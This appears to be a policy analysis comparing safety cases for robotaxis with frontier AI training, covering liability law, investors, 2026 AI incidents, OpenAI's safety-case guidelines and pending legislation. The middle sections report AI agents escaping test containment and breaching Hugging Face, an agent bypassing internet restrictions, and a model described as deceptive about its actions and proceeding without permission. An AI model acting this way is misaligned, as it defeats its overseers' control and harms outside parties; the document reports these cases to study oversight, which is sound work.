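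The Benavides verdict came years after Uber, Aurora and Waymo had published their work on safety cases, so it cannot have prompted any of them. It also concerned driver assistance rather than a driverless vehicle. It matters more for later decisions, because it awarded damages over a crash involving driver inattention. ISO's first SOTIF text had described such inattention as foreseeable three months before the crash, and a plaintiff can cite a passage like that to show that a carmaker should have foreseen the danger.

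### How a standard comes to define reasonable care

German law gives carmakers an unusually strong reason to follow published standards. Someone injured by a defective product can sue the maker for negligence, and once the victim proves the defect, the maker must show that it wasn't at fault. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice considered a car whose side airbags had fired as it drove through potholes. It held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the state of science and technology makes possible when the product goes on sale, and that following industry custom is not enough. The alleged failure closely resembles those SOTIF covers, since a sensor could have misread the road with no part broken.

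A published standard makes that test easier to apply. Before ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, a carmaker and a victim could each bring experts who disagreed about good practice for car electronics. Afterwards, the victim's expert could point to a step in the standard that the carmaker had skipped. Once SOTIF was out, a carmaker that never looked for triggering conditions would likewise have to explain why it ignored a method its own industry had published. Complying with a standard helps a carmaker's defence less than failing to comply hurts it, because the standard is a minimum and technical knowledge may have moved past it by the time the car goes on sale.

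This probably helps explain why established carmakers took up SOTIF early. It would also explain why they often cite standards by number, since a court can look up the number. But no public document shows a carmaker adopting SOTIF on its lawyers' advice, and these companies also needed approval from European authorities.

American courts also treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. The classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried such radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer could likewise lose a lawsuit even if none of its competitors writes safety cases, or even if its own safety case met UL 4600.

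Some legal tests would make a safety case matter less. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Autonomous Vehicles: Driverless Does Not Mean Liability-Less* (2026), ordinary product liability law will probably govern driverless vehicles in the United States until Congress acts. Plaintiffs' lawyers are starting to argue that a vehicle is defective if it doesn't behave as a reasonable consumer would expect. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that Koopman and his colleagues have proposed comparing the vehicle with an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Under either test, the jury looks mainly at how the car drove, so a safety case would be little help in defending a car that ran over someone a careful driver would have seen.

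### The document in the plaintiff's hands

A safety case can also be used in court against the company that wrote it. If the campus shuttle's engineers tested its glare detector only in June, a good safety case would record that nobody had tested it in December and that a manager accepted the risk until winter trials could start. If the shuttle then hit a student in December, the student's lawyer could obtain that record before trial and read it to the jury. Without the record, the company could at least claim that it hadn't considered winter conditions.

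That defence is weaker than it looks. Saying "We hadn't thought of it" comes close to admitting negligence if a standard tells developers to think of it, and emails or test logs may show that somebody did. Moore told William Blair that he expects plaintiffs to claim in every serious case that one more test would have prevented the crash. A developer with a safety case can answer with the reasons it wrote down before launch for thinking its testing sufficient, though the document will also show if those reasons were poor.

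A new EU directive on product liability will make it riskier for manufacturers to withhold evidence. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

Fear of lawsuits may therefore affect what companies include in their safety cases and how much they publish more than whether they write them. It gives companies a reason to publish a general framework and keep the detailed case private, as Aurora and Waymo do, though Waymo cites commercial secrecy. It may also lead them to omit unresolved risks, which would make a safety case less useful to the engineers who rely on it.

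### What investors paid for

Uber raised money for its self-driving division and listed its shares in the spring of 2019, a year after the Tempe crash. In April, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the division, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. The companies presented the deal as a way to speed up development and bring automated ride-hailing to market. In its listing prospectus that month, Uber warned that its business would suffer if competitors brought the technology to market first, or if people thought its vehicles were less safe than others.

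Speed comes first in both documents, and the prospectus treats safety partly as a matter of reputation. That fits a company that publishes safety reports, but Uber's Safety Case Framework came out in July, too late to win over investors before the investment deal and the stock market listing in May. The company's voluntary self-assessment of November 2018 came early enough that it could have been meant for them, but Pennsylvania's permit guidance explains it at least as well.

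In May 2018, two months after the Tempe crash, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $900 million due at closing and $1.35 billion due once Cruise's cars were ready for commercial deployment. A safety case was not the announced condition for the second payment. Cruise needed state permits to deploy commercially, so the investors were in effect relying on California's regulators to check safety, and those regulators didn't ask for a safety case at the time either. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in early 2022 and expected the second payment, but General Motors (GM) bought SoftBank's stake that March and invested the $1.35 billion itself.

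GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. The 2023 crash, which had taken Cruise off the road for months, must have made both problems worse. But GM did not say that Cruise's safety evidence was inadequate, and having a safety case did not keep Cruise funded. Other developers could just as easily conclude that slow progress is ruinous as that a crash is.

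Aurora is the only developer that included its safety case in what it told shareholders. It announced its plan to list on the stock market in July 2021, published its Safety Case Framework in August and began trading in November. This timing is consistent with investors being a cause. Urmson also presented the framework in commercial terms, calling it "the only way you can get to a safe, commercializable product" in Claims Journal's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safe for Public Roads?* (2021). But work on the framework may well have started before Aurora announced the listing, since a framework of that size takes time to write and Aurora had acquired Uber's safety staff months earlier.

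Aurora later told shareholders regularly how much of its safety case it had closed. In the autumn of 2024 it moved its planned driverless launch from the end of the year to April 2025. The original target, as Claims Journal reported in 2021, had been late 2023. Despite the delays, investors bought more than $1 billion of new shares in 2023 and 2024. The public figures may have helped by giving investors a way to track progress while Aurora had no revenue.

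Those share sales show that a company can postpone a launch because its safety case is unfinished and still raise money, but not that investors wanted the safety case itself. The progress figures also indicated how close the launch was, so a shareholder who cared only about the date had just as much reason to watch them. Aurora posts its 2025 safety report among its investor presentations, so it evidently considers shareholders part of the audience, but no public record shows a shareholder making an investment conditional on one.

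## The 2026 agent incidents and OpenAI's call for safety cases

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, learned of safety cases partly from the car industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended the method to them and cited Waymo's 2023 paper to show that developers of autonomous vehicles already used it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and in September OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs. The idea predates the break-in, but the break-in may explain why OpenAI took it up when it did.

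### The proposal and its critics

Buhl and colleagues took their definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence and their procedure from older industries, in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. The developer has the burden of proof, so everyone treats the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues trace the method's rise to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough.

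Their sketch for a current AI model uses an "inability argument", which is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The sketch allows a margin for a year of expected improvements, and the developer has to write a new case once the model exceeds that margin.

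An inability argument about hacking no longer works for a model that can break into computer systems. For such models, Buhl and colleagues expected developers to argue that their safeguards work, or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to show either reliably.

Feakins and colleagues object that this research mostly focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced the hazards throughout design, and that testing before release is only one step. They want AI developers to start identifying hazards before training. If developers borrow the name from aviation and nuclear power without the techniques, those industries' experience is no reason to expect the method to work. This criticism is fair, though even that experience is weaker evidence than it seems. Buhl and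 colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

The two papers also differ less than the criticism suggests. Buhl and colleagues mention that a safety case could inform a decision to begin a training run, and OpenAI later proposed using one at that point.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 overview on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's policy as requiring the company to develop an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

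### The break-in and the pauses

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

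The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, alongside reports from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

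OpenAI had already slowed its work by then. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The pause applied to its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

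The August post gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The post doesn't mention safety cases.

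In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Days later, on 28 September, it published its guidelines for safety cases.

### What the safety case must cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It presents the document as initial guidelines and says it is working on a framework.

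*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes three technical subjects that the safety case has to cover. The first is alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The team reviews its training tasks and scoring so that they don't reward cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested. For containment, the team secures and repeatedly attacks the isolated environment in which the model runs, and keeps records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, it has to show that its systems catch the known kinds of misbehaviour.

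Suppose, as an invented example, that a team claims no agent in a planned run can reach the open internet. It argues that the isolated environment blocks every connection and that monitors would catch an agent that got around the block. As evidence, it reports a month of simulated attacks, all of which failed. Under the guidelines, a second person then has to write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. That person might point out that the attacks used today's model, while the run will produce a more capable one. The training team has to respond, perhaps by repeating the attacks every week with the newest version.

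This problem is worse for AI training than for robotaxis. A robotaxi developer can assess a fixed version of its software before release, but a model changes during the training that its safety case is supposed to cover.

### Who can stop a run

The case and the dissent report go to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of these leaders can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the case in performance reviews.

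The guidelines also cover what happens if the safety case fails after training has begun:

- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts its plan for pausing every affected run.
- After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause in how the model was trained. OpenAI tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes the findings when the investigation ends.

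On paper this is the third degree of adoption, because OpenAI would make its own training depend on the safety case. The automatic pause is stricter than the rule OpenAI described in August, which expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and some of them are responsible for its research progress. Aurora's launch decision had a similar weakness. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give the board and technical staff a veto.

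He also doubts that completing everything on OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Someone must still argue that the safeguards are enough together, and OpenAI's guidelines leave that argument to each team.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Feakins and colleagues' objection to splitting a model's life into separate cases can therefore be raised against them. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a wider process. It lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

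OpenAI also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at about the time it published the guidelines. OpenAI's head of safety systems said in the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI attributed this costly safety decision to test results, not to an unfinished safety case.

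### Did the break-in cause the call for safety cases?

The guidelines came eleven weeks after the break-in, so the break-in could have prompted them. But they also came after the evidence about Astra's hacking ability and only days after the September incident, so the timing alone can't separate these possible causes.

OpenAI may also have been planning safety cases already. Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, returned to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led its safety cases programme, according to the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). The letter gives no start date for the programme, so it could have begun after July 2026. But the institute had made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Wang probably knew the method before she returned. Nat Beuse may similarly have brought the method from Uber to Aurora.

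OpenAI names the incident as a reason for its pause and its stronger safeguards, but its statements only weakly suggest a link between the incident and safety cases. It opens the September guidelines by saying that AI has entered a "new era", but doesn't name Hugging Face there. In November, it mentions safety cases in one paragraph and says in the next that it has strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face incident.

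Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both put safety cases into their policies before July 2026, so a company doesn't need such an incident to commit to them. However, those policies may have required little of the companies at first, if the duty applied only to models more capable than the ones they had at the time.

Anthropic responded to incidents in other ways. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September it promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). It later delayed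 the initial training of new models by six weeks, but said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom. None of these steps is a safety case, but Anthropic already had one in its policy, so it had less reason than OpenAI to announce the idea.

OpenAI's guidelines appear to draw on both Buhl and colleagues and the agent incidents. They describe safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries, with aviation and nuclear power as examples. This wording closely follows Buhl and colleagues, but it is standard, so OpenAI may have found it elsewhere. The guidelines also deal at length with isolation, monitoring and records that investigators can trust, which fits incidents in which agents had twice escaped containment.

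The September guidelines also have a wider scope than OpenAI's earlier frameworks, covering every frontier reinforcement learning run. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied mainly to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. The *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level. The break-in was probably one of two causes of the wider scope, since Astra would have forced OpenAI to protect its training more carefully anyway. Earlier research explains the choice of a safety case better than Astra or the break-in does.

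### Compared with Tempe

| | Tempe, 2018 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A pedestrian died | No reported injury |
| Victim | A woman whose family could make a claim | A company, which disclosed the attack itself |
| Published investigations | The NTSB, a federal agency with legal powers | OpenAI, METR and Redwood |
| Time to a published document | Sixteen months to Uber's Safety Case Framework | Eleven weeks to OpenAI's guidelines |

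OpenAI paused parts of its work although nobody had died, so a developer may stop even without physical harm. Uber stopped testing the day after its crash, but it also faced a state suspension and possible criminal charges.

The difference in speed is smaller than it looks, because Uber published a framework, while OpenAI published guidelines for one it was still writing. The voluntary self-assessment that Uber sent NHTSA after less than eight months may be a closer match for OpenAI's guidelines. OpenAI could also draw on two years of research into safety cases for its own kind of product, whereas Uber's staff worked before UL 4600 existed.

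### What invited reviewers can find

The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and evidence under section 1113 of title 49 of the US Code, whereas OpenAI's reviewers depend on an agreement with the company. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

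Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documentation, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

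Unlike the NTSB in its Tempe investigation, these reviewers can look for problems before an accident, with access to unreleased models and the people who train them. Outside reviewers can also work quickly. METR reported on the Hugging Face attack in about six weeks, while the NTSB took twenty months to adopt its Tempe report. Neither METR nor the NTSB can order a company to change.

The reviewers have much less control over what they investigate and publish. METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour that included internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example, but OpenAI agreed to a narrower first assessment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.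 If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

Under Apollo's terms, Uber could have declined to confirm what its operators told the NTSB about people crossing outside crosswalks. Apollo would then have needed to find supporting evidence in the vehicle data before publishing it.

None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, according to thezvi. The NTSB did check this at Uber, and blamed the company's safety culture. OpenAI may have a similar problem. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blamed the company's culture when he left, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. A former employee's criticism doesn't settle whether OpenAI has this problem, and an investigator would need access to management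 decisions to check.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to invited reviewers. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three warned in their letter that the dismissals would make others afraid to work openly with outside organisations. According to the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell a reviewer.

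Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, InfoCom reported on 1 December. The proposal, OpenAI's latest, doesn't settle what role outside authorities would have or who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify its published scores on this measure because it calculated them with internal code.

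## Law, insurance, investors and standards as levers on frontier AI developers

In late 2026 a frontier AI developer in the United States or the European Union can train and release a model without a regulator's permission. Several laws require the developer to publish or file safety documents, but none requires a permit beforehand, as California does for testing driverless vehicles.

### Documents to file, but no permit

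The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice from July 2025, which calls for two safety documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks across its models. In the Model Report, which covers one model, the developer has to justify why that model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

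The Model Report is in substance a safety case. The European Commission's AI Office receives it around the time the model reaches the market, but doesn't have to approve it before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict models after release. The EU therefore treats AI models much as the United States treats cars, leaving the maker to decide when its product is ready. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to show its compliance another way.

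In the United States, the states legislated first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028.

Buhl and colleagues describe a framework as a company-wide policy, whereas a safety case covers a single system and must also justify the policy. If a developer promises extra safeguards for models above some level of hacking ability, it has to explain in the safety case why models below that level are safe enough without them. For the campus shuttle, an auditor could confirm that the company ran every test in its plan, but in a safety case the company would have to explain why tests in June were enough.

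The White House accord of September 2026, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump, is less demanding than the state laws. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it is voluntary and largely concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits. The closest counterpart in automated driving is NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments, though the accord has the advantage of involving outside auditors.

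### The FRONTIER Act and its verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further by requiring two kinds of outside review. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed it. Those with at least $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of development spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

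The verifier would report at least every six months and also cover models the developer uses only internally. It would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. OpenAI, by contrast, can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its findings.

A verifier would also have more to lose than a UL 4600 assessor, because Commerce would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. For the annual audit, the developer and the auditor would be barred from having a financial interest in each other. Under such a rule, Aurora's choice of Edge Case would at least have been open to question, given Urmson's investment in the firm.

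The adequacy review covers much of what a safety case should cover, but the verifier, rather than the developer, makes the argument. The developer only describes its procedures, and the verifier has to work out whether they are enough.

The bill also has an unusual test of adequacy. Safeguards are good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If two models each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, one that helps develop medicines could pass while one that writes advertisements failed. The EU's rule for driverless vehicles compares risk only with risk, so a shuttle gets no extra allowance for being useful. The FRONTIER Act would give developers an incentive to make generous forecasts of their models' benefits, which verifiers would find hard to check.

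### Registration and emergency orders

Under one clause, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid. Although this looks like a permit, the statement contains only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. It resembles the registration and title that Texas required for a truck in 2017, which included no information about how well the truck drove.

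The government could stop a model only in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A permit system instead puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to persuade the authority before it can start.

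Even supporters of the bill see a gap between a critical report and an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, asked for more tools to make companies fix shortcomings early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Commerce could write rules on when a company must take corrective action, so the size of that gap would depend partly on those rules.

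A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a broader power to shut systems down. Developers would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill by days, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover that kind of incident.

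*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. The review would amount to a permit requirement if models had to pass it before release. The newsletter reports that OpenAI's lobbyists instead support provisions of the FRONTIER Act. It also warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could delay new models as effectively as a ban. That concern applies more to Gottheimer's plan, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to wait for the verifier's report before launching a model.

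None of this was law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, but AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain. The sponsors' first text would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on audits, transparency and incident reports, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand.

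| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Nearest thing to a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force, code voluntary | Model Report that justifies why the risks are acceptable |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework and a report on each model |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual audit |
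| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The verifier's judgement of whether safeguards are adequate |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Outside auditors' assessments |

### Insurance for losses that arrive together

Some insurers want to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply its own yet.

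Others sell cover to businesses that use AI. Armilla, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London, pays out if a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties cover for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Edge Case planned something similar for automated vehicles. But these products mostly cover everyday failures such as wrong answers and leaked data, and the customer is usually a company that deploys a model rather than the one that trained it.

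There is less evidence about the developers themselves, and no public record shows that a frontier developer's cover depends on a safety case. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Under the FRONTIER Act, an event counts as catastrophic from $1 billion in damage, and a $300 million policy would pay less than a third of that. As with robotaxis, an insurer has no reason to demand evidence about losses above its limit.

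The losses are hard to price because they could all happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million policies to 10,000 businesses, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of a total loss. If the businesses fail independently, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will see more than 20 claims only about once in 600 years. If all 10,000 instead use the same AI model and the loss comes from a flaw in it, the average is still $10 million a year, but it comes from a one in 1,000 chance each year that every business claims at once, for $10 billion, with no claims in other years. Premiums equal to the average loss would take 1,000 years to add up to that amount.

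Automated vehicles share software too, but they usually crash one at a time, and a company can ground its fleet after the first crash. A flaw in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of customers before anyone noticed.

Past claims can't show how likely such a year is. By the reasoning behind ISO's formula for test distances, three years without a disaster are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 63 percent. A century without one would lower that limit only to 3 percent, and developers replace their models every few months. With so little else to go on, an insurer should want the developer's safety argument more than a motor insurer does. It would still struggle to set a premium from that argument, and excluding the risk is simpler.

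### Lawsuits over a model's part in the harm

Courts could put pressure on AI developers even if no insurer is involved. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges people could sue it over harm its models cause. The EU's new product liability directive counts software as a product, so a European court could order an AI developer to disclose evidence, just as it could a carmaker.

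An AI developer's part in a harm would often be harder to prove than a robotaxi company's part in a crash. When a robotaxi hits someone, the vehicle is at the scene and its logs record what it did. If a criminal uses a model to help break into a hospital's computers, the hospital has to show that the model made a real difference to the attack, and it may be unable to find or sue the criminal, who is most to blame.

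Published frameworks could help such a plaintiff, because they give a court a company's own account of what care requires. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would add to the evidence by requiring a developer to keep the full audit report for as long as one of its frontier models is in use, plus five years. A developer that ignored its auditor's advice would therefore have to keep proof that it did. This legal risk gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to promise little in them.

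### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned stock market listing, is dated 26 October. In it, the company says it tries to reduce catastrophic risks, but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Securities law gives companies a strong reason to include such warnings, because investors who lose money can sue over a danger that the prospectus left out, and a warning protects the company whether or not it does anything about the danger.

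Aurora told its shareholders what proportion of its safety case it had closed. Published accounts of Anthropic's filing describe no comparable measure and no safety condition on the money. Shareholders would find it hard to insist on either, because the public shares carry no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times columnist. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi, that the founders will largely keep control through a special share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect the company's mission. He also doubts that the trust is equipped to oversee AI safety.

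Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote are free to delay a model for safety reasons or to release it early.

Frontier AI developers' spending commitments make delay expensive. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At that rate, it would owe SpaceXAI about $4.3 billion for a pause as long as the six-week training delay it announced earlier. It could use the machines to serve customers during the pause, so it wouldn't waste the whole sum.

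The filing also describes a conflict between speed and safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones, and claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Investors who buy the shares accept this risk when they fund the plan.

OpenAI's best-documented funding condition concerned its corporate structure, not safety testing. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year. SoftBank's earlier deal with Cruise had also tied a payment to commercial readiness. The safety terms in OpenAI's restructuring came from public officials. Delaware's attorney general, whose consent OpenAI needed, obtained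 commitments that a safety committee would keep the power to halt a model's release.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's rules on pausing are the clearest evidence of how competition affects a safety commitment. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It replaced that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

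Competition appears in the terms of the commitment itself, whereas its influence usually has to be inferred from timing or from what a company left unsaid. In process-tracing terms, this is close to a smoking gun for competition's role in weakening the pledge. It doesn't show that investors asked for the change, though they would worry about falling behind as much as the founders would. It also doesn't show that Anthropic will never stop, since the company paused some of its riskier training in August without the old promise. Mowshowitz finds the same distinction in the filing, where the company commits itself to outside evaluators but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

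Anthropic's filing lists as a risk that competitive pressure could draw the company away from its mission, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Aurora also had competitors and repeatedly moved its launch date, but it kept its promise to close its safety case before launching. That promise covered one truck service on one route, which may have made it easier to keep than a promise about every future model.

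### Standards that do not yet exist

AI has a published counterpart to the safety management system (SMS), but not to UL 4600. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to the standard. Like an SMS, the certification concerns how a company manages risk, so an assessor can grant it without deciding whether a particular model is safe.

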